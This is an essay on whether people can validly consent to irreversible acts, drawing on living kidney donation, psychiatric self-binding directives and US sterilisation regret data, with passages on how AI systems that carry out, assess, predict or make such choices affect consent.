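# Can people give valid consent to irreversible changes managed by AI?

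## What valid consent requires, and what changes when an AI manages an irreversible step

Valid consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. The person who gives it must be capable of deciding, informed, and free from undue pressure. Doctors need it before they operate, and it distinguishes borrowing from theft and sex from rape. It matters most when nobody can reverse the act. An AI system may carry out an irreversible act, judge whether the person is fit to consent to it, predict what the person would choose, or make the choice itself. Whether the person's consent is still valid may depend on which of these the system does.

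Suppose Martin offers one of his kidneys to his sister Ruth, whose kidneys have failed. A surgeon who took the kidney without asking would do him a terrible wrong, but the same operation does not wrong him if he agrees to it. Philosophers call this the "moral magic" of consent, a phrase from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. Martin's consent removes a duty that the surgeon owed to him in particular, but other objections can remain. His health may make the operation too dangerous. Under the UK's Human Tissue Act 2004, even with Martin's consent, the surgeon commits an offence by operating before the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, has approved the donation.

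The idea that patients must agree to what doctors do is fairly recent. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts it with ancient Greek medicine, in which a text attributed to Hippocrates advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient". The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential in medical research. Over the 20th century, the requirement came to dominate ordinary medicine as well.

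### Capacity, information and pressure

Living organ donation illustrates the three conditions well because someone has to check each of them. The Human Tissue Authority sets out the rules in *Donation of solid organs and tissue for transplantation* (2023), a code of practice for transplant teams.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice about a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, Martin must be able to do all of these things to have capacity for this decision. The law presumes that he can, so anyone who doubts his capacity has to prove that he lacks it. Many Western legal systems start from the same presumption, as Hawkins and Charland note in *Decision-Making Capacity* (2008). Because capacity is specific to a decision and a time, Martin might have it for a blood test but not for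 a kidney donation, or lose it for an afternoon.

The transplant team must tell Martin about every material risk, including the risk that he dies. A risk is material if a reasonable person in his position would be likely to think it significant, or if the team knows, or ought to know, that Martin himself would. The team must also tell him that the kidney may fail in Ruth's body. He may still not understand all of this. Eyal reports that many research participants misjudge statistical risks, or do not grasp that they may receive a placebo, even after an explanation in plain terms. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, while others think a serious misunderstanding makes consent invalid.

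Coercion can also make consent invalid. Eyal reports that most philosophers think coercion involves a threat to leave someone much worse off than she is now, or than she has a right to be, if she refuses. By that definition, Ruth's illness does not coerce Martin, however few choices it leaves him. If it did, no very sick patient could validly agree to an unpleasant drug that was her only hope. But it would be coercion if his parents threatened to disown him for refusing. To check for such pressure, an independent assessor, who has no connection to the family and did not explain the risks to Martin, interviews brother and sister separately and then together. The assessor also looks for signs of payment, since paying for a kidney can lead to three years in prison. The Authority then has to judge whether anyone has put so much pressure on Martin that the decision is no longer his own.

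How fully a person must meet each condition depends on what is at stake. Eyal argues that riskier, more intimate and more life-changing interventions require more robust consent. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, observes that people choose a sweater more carefully when the shop gives no refunds. Irreversibility raises the standard for capacity, information and freedom from pressure, but it doesn't add a new condition.

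### Permission, promise and transfer

Martin's consent to surgery is a permission that he can normally take back. He can change his mind "right up to the time of surgery", according to NHS Blood and Transplant's leaflet *Could I be a living kidney donor?* This is revocable consent, which the person can withdraw, with effect, before or during the act.

A promise binds the person who makes it. If Martin promises to drive Ruth to the hospital and then says he takes it back, he still owes her the lift. A transfer ends the giver's claim to a thing. If Martin gives Ruth his watch, he can't reclaim it by changing his mind a week later. Sun accepts that people can irrevocably give away property this way, but denies that they can irrevocably give permission to touch or control their bodies.

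Writers on AI sometimes use "consent" to cover both permission and promise. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes consent both as a gateway that lets others in and as a commitment that binds the parties. Kidney exchange shows why it is better to keep the two separate. Suppose Martin wants to give Ruth a kidney, but his does not match. Software can assemble a chain in which a stranger gives a kidney to Ruth and Martin gives his to somebody else's relative. The hospitals must approve the chain before anyone schedules surgery. If Ruth's operation comes first, Martin has only promised his kidney when she receives hers, and nobody may operate on him if he then refuses. To avoid this, the first exchange programmes performed all the donors' operations at the same time.

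The worry turned out to be exaggerated. Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues (2017), in *Broken Chains and Reneging*, reviewed 1,748 transplants that the largest American exchange registry arranged between 2008 and May 2016. Of the 407 donors who were due to give a kidney more than a day after their own relative had received one, six (1.5%) decided not to go ahead. In 2009 Gentry and colleagues had simulated 5% of such donors backing out every month, which broke 17 of 48 chains. In the registry, donors who changed their minds broke 6 of 344. The registry gives priority to patients who lose their donor in this way, and every patient in a broken chain later received a transplant. These donors had all passed medical and psychiatric evaluations, which probably selected the more determined ones, so the figures may not apply to people who agree to something with less thought. Still, a large programme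 ran on promises to donate, even though nobody could force a donor into surgery. If Martin had backed out, the patient waiting for his kidney could fairly have blamed him, but the surgeon would still have had no permission to operate.

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, points out that autonomy, the right to run one's own life, does not explain why Martin's refusal today should outweigh his agreement last week, since a man who follows his own earlier decision is also running his own life. Dougherty instead asks what would happen if consent worked like a promise, so that nobody could take it back. Such a rule would help people who expect to lose their nerve. But people sometimes agree foolishly or learn something new before the act takes place, and a mistaken permission over one's own body is usually worse than a missed chance to bind oneself. Revocable consent is also easier to respect,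 because a surgeon can ask Martin what he wants now instead of relying on memories of what he agreed to last week and on what conditions. Dougherty concedes that part of this is guesswork, since nobody has lived under a rule that makes consent irrevocable.

Sun's reason is more specific to bodies. In a 2013 video, a woman on a canyon-swinging trip stands at the edge of a cliff and begs her boyfriend not to push her, but he does. Earlier that day she had told him to push her if she could not jump, and she was glad afterwards that he had. Sun thinks he still wronged her. People experience the world through their bodies, and in Sun's view nobody has the authority to take away their future self's means of protecting that body, even if that future self is too frightened to think straight.

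Dougherty disagrees with Sun here. His principle protects a refusal only if it comes from someone in a suitable state of mind. If a patient has chosen surgery without anaesthetic and then cries out for it to stop, Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly continue, while Sun calls that a violation. It is also hard to say what a suitable state of mind is. In Homer, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to his death. Dougherty discusses a version, which he credits to the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but gives him new goals. The audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up, but Dougherty shared the minority's intuition. The same disagreement arises over self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, in which people ask in advance that others overrule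 their later refusals in stated circumstances.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which withdrawing consent can no longer change the outcome. For Martin, it comes when the surgeon removes the kidney. The Human Tissue Authority lets him withdraw at any time before then, and the assessor must report whether he understands this. His last practical chance comes earlier, when the anaesthetic takes effect. After that he can't ask the surgeon to stop, so he depends entirely on someone else being ready to halt the operation. Surgeons do sometimes stop at that stage. Cowan and colleagues list two donors whose operations the surgeons abandoned because of complications during surgery.

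Once the kidney is out, Martin can no longer stop the donation by withdrawing his consent. He may come to regret it bitterly, but the surgeon had his permission at the time, so the regret does not turn the operation into an assault. Dougherty says something similar about a fashionable tattoo that its owner will enjoy for a good while and then dislike. On Sun's view, later gratitude does not make up for missing consent either. Sun imagines a surgeon, very good at predicting who will be pleased, who repairs a patient's broken nose and adds cosmetic work that the patient had clearly refused. The patient loves his new nose but still has a complaint against the surgeon. The philosopher Eric Chwang disagrees, holding that not minding afterwards can have the same moral effect as agreeing beforehand.

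Martin still has a say in what happens to him after the donation, such as follow-up treatment. But every protection for the donation itself has to operate before the kidney leaves his body.

### Irreversible outcomes and irrevocable authority

Losing a kidney is an irreversible outcome, meaning that nobody can undo it without unacceptable expense or harm, no matter who later wants to. Martin makes this choice once. He can know fairly well what he is agreeing to, and the surgeon's permission ends with the operation.

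In a different version of the case, Martin signs a document that lets a hospital's AI system decide, for the rest of his life, which of his tissues Ruth needs, and he has no way to cancel it. The system would then hold irrevocable authority, meaning that the people who granted it can no longer take it back. If the system only ever took blood, which his body replaces, no single decision would do lasting harm, but Martin would still be unable to get out of the arrangement. The opposite combination is much more common. Martin can dismiss his surgeon at any time before the operation, so the surgeon's authority is revocable, but what the surgeon does with it is permanent.

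Someone who grants a lasting power to decide also needs far more foresight. Sun argues that to give informed but irrevocable consent, a person would need to know about all the future situations it covered, including how she herself would have changed by then. Martin might come close to that for one operation next Tuesday, but he cannot for a lifetime of decisions by a system whose choices he has not seen.

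Such grants are already viewed with suspicion. Eyal notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that voters hand many decisions to representatives but cannot sign away the right to vote. Bioethicists usually frown on patients giving blanket consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. People cannot agree to become slaves, and Eyal suggests that they may also be unable to waive the right not to enter a medical trial with no exit. He finds it much easier to accept a waiver that the patient can cancel, as when she asks her doctor to decide for her unless she says otherwise. He also admits that philosophers still need a theory of which rights people can waive. The lack of one matters more as the grants get larger, up to agreements by a whole society to give up its freedom to an AI.

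### Actual, advance and hypothetical consent

In the plainest case, a person gives actual consent at the time of the act or shortly before it. Words are not always necessary; holding out an arm may be enough for a blood test. Advance consent is also actually given, but earlier, for a time when the person may be unable to decide. Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give under stated conditions. It is a claim about what the person is like rather than an act, and it can be true of someone who has never considered the question.

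Suppose a car accident leaves Martin unconscious before he has agreed to anything, and everyone who knows him is certain he would give Ruth a kidney. Even then, a surgeon in England and Wales could take the kidney only if a court first declared the removal lawful and a panel of the Human Tissue Authority then approved it. If Martin had made a valid advance refusal to donate while he had capacity, no court could override it.

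Doctors rely on hypothetical consent in emergencies, when the patient is unconscious and nobody can find out her wishes in time. They often call it presumed consent, a term that Eyal says can mean two things. It can mean that the patient presumably did consent, which is usually a fiction, or that she presumably would have consented if she had been able to decide, which is often true. How much hypothetical consent can permit is a further question, and it becomes more pressing when software can guess what a patient would have chosen.

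### Four roles for an AI

In Martin's case, a doctor states that he has capacity, an assessor interviews him, the Authority approves or refuses, a surgeon operates, and Martin makes the choice. An AI could take over some of these tasks, and the effect on consent depends on which ones.

If the AI only carries out the choice, as a surgical robot might, Martin has still decided for himself, but withdrawing his consent may be harder. A surgeon can hear him say "stop" as the team wheels him in, whereas a machine needs some way to receive that message and must respond before the point of no return. The faster the machine works, the less time there is to stop it. Dougherty argues that a present refusal is easy to respect, but he has in mind someone who is in the room and can ask. Software acting remotely on an instruction given several weeks earlier may have no other information about what Martin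 wants.

People may also lack the information that valid consent requires, because they may not foresee what a system will do with their permission. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also make the actor's voice endorse a politician. If the actor then withdraws consent, removing the recordings' influence from the model is difficult and expensive, even with techniques designed for the purpose, so the training is for practical purposes irreversible. An AI may also affect people who gave it no permission, and its user's consent does not cover them. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) gives the example of a software agent that posts a photograph of its user with her friends.

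An AI that assesses Martin's capacity could wrongly find him incapable and take the decision away from him, or wrongly find him capable and lead the surgeon to act on invalid consent. The law presumes that Martin has capacity, and a system that required every donor to prove their capacity would reverse that presumption. The Human Tissue Authority also expects its assessors to give reasons for their conclusions so that whoever takes the final decision can exercise independent judgement, which a score without reasons would not allow.

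Prediction raises a more basic problem because it can leave out the act of consent. Singh describes two accounts of what consent is: a mental act, or a communication that confers a power on someone else. A forecast that Martin would agree is neither of these, since Martin has done nothing. Eyal foresees patients who refuse treatment that a reliable algorithm predicts they will be glad to have had, and asks why anyone should honour the refusal. Sun's nose surgeon is a human version of that algorithm, and the example is a strong reason to keep asking patients who can answer. Prediction is easier to justify when the patient cannot answer, since somebody will have to guess anyway. If Martin sees the forecast before he decides, it may push him towards the predicted answer, which also casts doubt on whether his consent is voluntary.

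Suppose, finally, that the AI makes the choice. Martin has then consented, at most, to the arrangement, and not to the operation the AI selects. He does not know what the system will decide, and if he cannot refuse the result, the decision is no longer voluntary in any useful sense. He may not have consented even to the arrangement. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) separates which procedure selects an outcome from whether the people affected authorised that procedure. A hospital could install a system that allocates every kidney and meet no protest, but this would not show that anyone had agreed, since people may have had no way to opt out or found it too burdensome to object. The paper's own standard, that every affected party must authorise a decision, is stricter than most institutions could satisfy, but the distinction between control and authorisation does not depend on it.

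A single system could hold several of these roles. The Human Tissue Authority does not let the person who explained the risks to Martin also interview him about pressure. A system that predicted his consent, certified his capacity and booked the operating theatre would need a similar outside check, because a single mistake about Martin could affect all three steps without anybody noticing.

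## Psychiatric directives that ask for future refusals to be overruled

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who is well for long periods between episodes of mania and depression. When manic he feels inspired and tireless, lets strangers into his home and challenges crack dealers. During one episode people took his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. He has gone into hospital about twenty times and thinks that compulsory treatment started too late. His family notice the early signs and tell his doctors, but at that stage P refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so the doctors usually cannot insist. When he is well, he asks them to insist next time, even though he hates compulsory treatment.

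P wants a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about these directives for more than forty years. Their main attraction is earlier treatment. The ethicist Matthé Scholten explains in a 2023 press release from Ruhr University Bochum that compulsory treatment requires a risk of significant harm to health, but financial and social damage often comes sooner. Software that acts on an old instruction raises the same question as these directives, whether an earlier permission can outweigh a present refusal.

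### From drafting to review

Gergel and Owen describe how a directive could work. P writes it while he is well. A clinician checks that he has capacity, that nobody is pressuring him, and that his past episodes support the treatment he is asking for. P then lists the behaviour that shows a manic episode is starting, including fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He can also say how many of these signs must appear before anyone acts.

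When they do appear, the team first offers him the treatment. If he refuses, doctors assess his capacity straight away, using what he wrote about how he changes. They may detain and treat him only if they find that he lacks capacity, and a tribunal or court supervises them as it would for any other patient. The directive can also suggest how long the treatment should last and how to tell that he has recovered. Once he has capacity again, he can rewrite or cancel the directive.

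People learn from using a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch patient who said she learned more each time she fell ill, and could eventually list which drugs she liked and disliked.

Many healthy people travel and talk about philosophy, so in Gergel and Owen's design, P's signs are a reason to assess him but not enough by themselves to detain him. They contrast this with a woman's directive, written under the first Dutch law, that allowed six weeks of compulsory treatment if she showed any two of eight signs, including unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner.

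### Dutch and English law

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. Patients' organisations had asked for one so that patients could get compulsory treatment before they became dangerous. Under the rules in force since January 2020, anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can write a directive with the professional treating them, and an independent doctor must confirm their capacity. The directive must state the circumstances for treatment, the treatment to be given, its maximum length and when it must stop.

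Few people use the law, partly because it is so slow. A three-country comparison by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, whereas a patient can deteriorate within days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whom everyone, including the court, agreed should be treated immediately. The authorisation did not come within three days, as it should have. The researchers propose that a psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

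In England and Wales, P can put his request in an advance statement under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, but the statement is not binding. Before he can be detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, two doctors and a specialist professional, often a social worker, must still agree that detention is necessary. They can consider the statement when they decide.

The Mental Health Act 2025 keeps this arrangement but gives written wishes more weight. Section 44 creates "advance choice documents", in which people with capacity record decisions, wishes or feelings that will matter if they later lack capacity. These can include wishes about hospital admission, so P could record his request. Health bodies must arrange information and help for people who might want a document. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that this falls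 short of the statutory right a parliamentary committee had recommended. Clinicians must consider the document, and NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, expects that they will have to give a reason if they don't follow it.

P still cannot authorise his own detention. The Act may even make it harder for him to get the early admission he wants, because it requires clear evidence of a risk of serious harm before anyone can detain him. Section 44 was not in force at Royal Assent, and the law firm Hempsons, in *The Mental Health Act 2025*, thought most of the reforms were unlikely to take effect for about two years. Full implementation may take ten years.

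### What people with bipolar disorder think

In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed the 20,134 people on its mailing list a survey asking whether an advance care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the answers of the 565 people who gave usable reasons, of whom 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against. Support looks higher in this smaller group partly because neutral respondents were much less likely to explain their answers.

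Among the supporters, 89% said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell, and many described a definite switch into a state in which they could not make decisions properly. One supporter who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Only 13% mentioned practical benefits of any kind, although lawyers and ethicists usually defend self-binding as a way to limit damage.

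Of the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was valid. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and was far more destructive when depressed, but did not expect a psychiatrist to believe this. An overlapping 40% thought self-binding was disrespectful or threatened their rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." About half had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document.

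The survey cannot show how common these views are among people with bipolar disorder. The response rate was only 5.6%, counting patients and carers together, and people already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Most of the 565 were white British women, and many had degrees. The question may also have encouraged agreement, since it began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It did not mention detention, and at least one opponent was worried instead about a plan that kept a dangerously ill person out of hospital. But many respondents could draw on their own experience, since a third had been through compulsory detention (36% of supporters and 25% of opponents).

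### Jessica's relapse

Until recently nobody had published a detailed account of someone using a self-binding directive in a crisis. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) provides one. "Jessica", a widow in her fifties with two dependent children, had lived with bipolar disorder for decades. She was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she became manic. She joined a project in South East London that helped patients write advance documents. Each document took a little under two hours of staff time on average.

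At the first meeting with her psychiatrist, Jessica had capacity but was noticeably low. She found it hard to imagine recovering or to think of different ways things might go, so the team postponed the meeting until she was better. In the finished document she listed her signs of mania, such as spending lots of money, not sleeping and inviting "random people" into her life, and said she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". She named the drugs she could tolerate and warned against olanzapine, because it made her gain weight and she would stop taking it. Staff put the document in her records in August 2021 with an alert requiring them to read it.

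When she relapsed, she first agreed with what she had written. As the mania grew worse, she rejected it, arguing that she had been depressed when she wrote it and that her present wishes should count instead. Her objection was partly true, but the document included a note in her own words that her depression had lifted and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. The assessors detained her under the Mental Health Act.

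When a researcher asked Jessica about it in October 2023, almost a year later, she said the staff had been right to follow the wishes she had expressed when well, and she kept the self-binding part. But the assessment had frightened her, with so many people coming into her home, and she added that the police should attend only if necessary.

Jessica's approval counts for more than ordinary gratitude after compulsory treatment because she had also asked for the treatment beforehand. In the 1970s Stone and Stromberg proposed what became known as the "thank you" theory, which holds that coercion can be justified if the patient loses capacity, regains it and then approves. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the theory did not include a request made in advance. Still, hers is a single case, which the researchers picked partly because she relapsed during the study and was keen to tell her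 story. It also cannot show that the directive got her into hospital any sooner, since the assessors had to find that she met the usual legal criteria and might have detained her anyway.

The alert had little effect. At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, but only two, both psychiatrists from a team that had taken part in the project, used the document in planning her treatment. This is a particular problem for self-binding because a patient may give up the power to refuse in return for promises that the staff never read. The exchange can be uneven even when staff do read the document. One Dutch patient had asked for a drug that treats side effects instead of an antipsychotic. His doctors did not give him the drug, probably because it would not have treated his psychosis. He told van Melle and colleagues that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists.

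### Does binding oneself extend autonomy or override it?

*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles, in which some argued that self-binding directives promote autonomy and others that they diminish it. Some supporters also expected less harm, better relationships and even less coercion, since a reminder of the directive may persuade someone to accept help voluntarily. Critics also worried about legal obstacles, the difficulty of assessing capacity, and whether the person who signs is in the relevant sense the same person who later refuses.

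If autonomy means freedom from interference now, a self-binding directive reduces it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which takes a strong line of this kind, wants to abolish all involuntary treatment and rejects the idea that people can lose their legal right to decide because their decision-making is impaired. Yet it also says that all disabled people have the right to plan in advance. Gergel and colleagues argue that the Committee's position leaves no legal basis for self-binding, and so takes away an option that many patients want.

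Supporters appeal to precedent autonomy, the claim that a person's earlier competent wishes should govern after they lose capacity. Gergel and Owen think bipolar disorder suits this idea unusually well. P has been manic many times and has recovered each time, so he can compare the two states, and he will be able to judge what his doctors did once he recovers again, unlike a person with advanced dementia. P also differs from someone who locks away money for Christmas because he is bad at saving. That person still knows he should save when he is tempted to spend, whereas P, when manic, believes that he is well and that everybody else is mistaken.

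One view is that the well P is the real one. Jessica thought something similar about herself, and described mania as another personality taking over. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, object that this view assumes what it needs to prove. People's values change, and a destructive or impulsive wish can still be their own. They suspect that claims about what a patient "really" wants are often paternalism in disguise. Their suspicion is understandable, because people hardly ever identify the real self as the one with the impulsive wishes.

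The survey respondent who valued mania could decline to sign a directive, but that does not explain why Jessica's judgement when well should override her judgement when manic. If Sun is right about the woman whose boyfriend pushed her off the cliff, Jessica's earlier request and later thanks are not enough to justify overruling her either. Jessica's case is different because she had temporarily lost the ability to weigh the decision. If that is right, the case for overruling her rests on capacity and does not need a theory of the true self. A directive is then much harder to defend if the person still has capacity when someone enforces it.

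### Overruling someone who still has capacity

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, defend enforcing these directives even when the patient may still have capacity. They focus on "spiralling", the stage between being well and relapsing. In their example, Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia, stays well on medication until she decides she no longer needs it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, then disappears and lives on the streets until the police bring her to hospital. The best time to stop this is near the beginning, when Lucy might well pass a test of capacity.

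Their first argument is that competence comes in degrees. Lucy may be competent enough to refuse treatment under ordinary rules but less competent than when she signed the directive. Doctors could therefore give more weight to her earlier decision, or require greater competence before she can override a carefully considered directive. They also argue that the directive protects what matters most to her, and that doctors who ignore it may be guilty of neglect, because she depends on them and asked for their help in advance.

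They also compare doctors to a passer-by who grabs a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. The passer-by may hold him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. Similarly, doctors would treat Lucy only until they could tell whether she had changed her mind or was becoming ill. The comparison is weaker than it looks because telling the man about the bridge takes seconds, while treating Lucy could take weeks and involve drugs that she has competently refused.

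Standing and Lawlor suggest judging whether a change of mind is genuine by when and how it happens. A patient who makes an appointment to cancel his directive has probably reconsidered, whereas one who first mentions it after the police have arrested him and a friend has explained that the patient had stopped his medication probably has not. This is sensible evidence, but people often put off paperwork, and a patient who changed his mind in March and did nothing about it would look the same in June as one who was relapsing.

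Lundahl and colleagues argue that doctors should not use compulsory admission for people with borderline personality disorder who ask for it. People with this disorder often have intense emotional crises and urges to harm themselves. In Sweden, some come to emergency departments and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they do not trust themselves to stay. Doctors sometimes go along with this, although Swedish mental health law does not provide for it. Lundahl and colleagues object that these patients usually keep their decision-making capacity even in a crisis, and that the law presumes capacity where there is doubt. In their view, holding these patients after they change their minds would wrongly bind them to an earlier choice.

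The benefits are doubtful too. No good evidence shows that hospital admission prevents suicide in this group, and British guidelines warn that taking over responsibility may weaken a patient's ability to cope with the next crisis. Lundahl and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether a single night's detention has these effects. They also do not rule out directives for conditions such as mania, in which people do lose capacity. Their argument is therefore strong against self-binding for people who keep their capacity, but it does not count against the directive Gergel and Owen designed for P.

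Under that "capacity-sensitive" design, staff may enforce the directive only after the person has lost capacity, and anyone who still has capacity can cancel it immediately. This answers the main objection, and some evidence suggests it would cover most manic patients. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. But those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital. P wants help earlier, "even if I seem to still have some control", and nobody knows how many people lack capacity at that stage. If P still has capacity then, a capacity-sensitive directive will not give him the early admission he asked for.

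Gergel and Owen hope to narrow this gap by letting the directive inform the assessment. Early in an episode P may argue coherently, and a doctor who has never met him could easily miss how far he has moved from his usual values. P's own description in the directive would help, but it could also mislead the doctor into treating talk of philosophy as proof of incapacity because P once called it a bad sign. In *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study by Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), patients and professionals suggested that more than one psychiatrist should assess capacity. They feared that a patient could be wrongly judged to have capacity or to lack it, both at that assessment and later, when the patient wants to revoke the directive.

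Suppose a program on P's phone monitored his sleep, speech and spending for the signs he had listed. It might detect them before his doctors did. In one Dutch case, a woman's sister rang to say that she was becoming ill, but the staff had seen her the day before and thought nothing was wrong. The sister was proved right within weeks. If the program could only call in doctors to assess P, a false alarm would lead to an unwelcome visit. Under a directive like the one that required two signs out of eight, the same false alarm could supply the grounds for detaining him. Even if the program predicted relapse very accurately, that would not show whether P understands what he is refusing today.

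Most treatment requested in these directives is temporary. The patient leaves hospital, recovers, and can change the directive before the next episode, as Jessica did, or cancel it. Standing and Lawlor rely on this to answer John Stuart Mill, who thought the state should not enforce a contract to become a slave because it would give up all future freedom. P cannot get back the weeks he spends on a ward, and compulsory treatment may leave him with bad memories. But he can lose his home and relationships because of mania, and some of those losses are permanent. He is asking to lose his freedom temporarily to prevent them, and he can decide afterwards whether it was worth it.

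## Sterilisation: waiting periods and measured regret

A patient can rewrite a self-binding directive after each episode, but a woman who asks a surgeon to cut, close or remove her fallopian tubes decides once. Surgeons can sometimes rejoin tubes that they did not remove, but *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.6% of the women who wanted a reversal had had one. Sterilisation is still the most common contraceptive method among American women aged 15 to 49. About 18% of them rely on it, according to *Permanent Contraception* (2024), an ethics statement by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG). Since the 1970s the US government has required a waiting period for the sterilisations it pays for, and researchers have followed sterilised women for long enough to measure how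 many come to regret the operation.

### The thirty-day rule

Suppose Carla, who is 26, is expecting her third child and wants to be sterilised straight after the birth. She has Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires her to be at least 21 when she signs the consent form and to have the operation between 30 and 180 days later. If she signs three weeks before her due date, she can't have the operation straight after the birth unless the baby comes at least nine days late. If she signs when she is ten weeks pregnant, the form will probably expire before the birth. The minimum wait is 72 hours if she has a premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery, although for a premature delivery she must still have signed at least 30 days before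 her due date.

The Medicaid regulations on informed consent also require someone to tell a woman aloud that doctors consider the operation irreversible, what other methods exist, and that she can change her mind at any time before surgery without losing her care or benefits. The regulations forbid anyone to take her consent while she is in labour, seeking an abortion or drunk, but they don't apply to women with private insurance.

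The promise about benefits was a response to threats to withdraw welfare. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked an X on a form. In the lawsuit that followed, *Relf v. Weinberger*, a federal court found that such threats had pushed an unknown number of poor people into sterilisation. Chiang and colleagues date the compulsory consent form to 1976, and the government published the current regulation in November 1978.

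Requiring a signed form and a waiting period did not prevent later abuses. ACOG describes more than 140 women who had publicly funded sterilisations in California prisons between 2006 and 2010. All had signed consent forms, but investigators found that staff had filled in many forms improperly and had broken the waiting period, and that some of the women had not wanted the operation. The women also reported heavy pressure from prison and hospital doctors. Even a properly observed wait would have done little to relieve that pressure, because the women would still have been in prison a month later. ACOG instead recommends special oversight and, ideally, a record that the woman had asked for sterilisation before her imprisonment.

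### How many women regret it

The main long-term evidence comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which recruited women at several medical centres and interviewed them over the following years. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues, 1999) analysed data on 11,232 women aged 18 to 44 who were sterilised between 1978 and 1987. The probability of expressing regret at an interview within 14 years was 20.3% for women sterilised at 30 or younger and 5.9% for older women. Other differences between the groups explained part of that gap, and after adjustment for them the younger women were about 1.9 times as likely to express regret.

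Among the younger women, regret also depended on how recently they had given birth. It reached 22.3% for those who had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth and fell to 8.3% for those who waited eight years or more. It was lowest, at 6.3%, among women who had never had children. Doctors were probably reluctant to operate on childless women, so those who had the operation may have been unusually determined.

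Regret took a long time to appear. An earlier CREST analysis, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), found that 2.0% of 5,022 women regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. Women who come to regret sterilisation have often experienced something they did not foresee, such as a new marriage or the death of a child.

More recent figures come from the National Survey of Family Growth, a government survey that interviews a new sample of women each time. They vary a good deal with the definition of regret. *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age* (Danvers and Evans, 2022) counted women who had had a reversal or definitely wanted one. Of 1,549 sterilised women interviewed between 2015 and 2019, 10.2% met that definition. The rate was 12.6% among those sterilised between the ages of 21 and 30, and 6.7% among those sterilised later. Chiang and colleagues also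 counted women who "probably" wanted a reversal, and found a rate of 21.3% for 2022–2023, down from 26.8% for 2006–2010. Only 13.5% definitely wanted one in 2022–2023. In the survey's 1982 round, 26% of sterilised women said they wanted more children but only 10% wanted to reverse the operation, according to GLOWM's *Sterilization*, a reference article for gynaecologists.

The newer studies differ on whether age at sterilisation predicts regret. Chiang and colleagues found that women sterilised at 30 or younger had about twice the odds of wanting a reversal, even after adjusting for income, number of children and other differences. In Danvers and Evans's analysis, age at sterilisation was no longer linked to regret after similar adjustments, but women who were older when interviewed were less likely to report it. That could mean regret fades, perhaps because a woman has less use for a reversal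 at 48 than she did at 35. The CREST figure would not show this, because it counts any woman who ever expressed regret, even if she later stopped feeling it.

The studies also had conflicting results for women without children. In the 2006–2019 surveys, Chiang and colleagues found that childless women were much more likely than mothers to want a reversal, the opposite of the CREST result. But fewer than 1% of the sterilised women in those surveys were childless, so the finding rests on a few dozen people at most and is weak support for refusing sterilisation to a childless woman who asks for it.

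### What the delay costs

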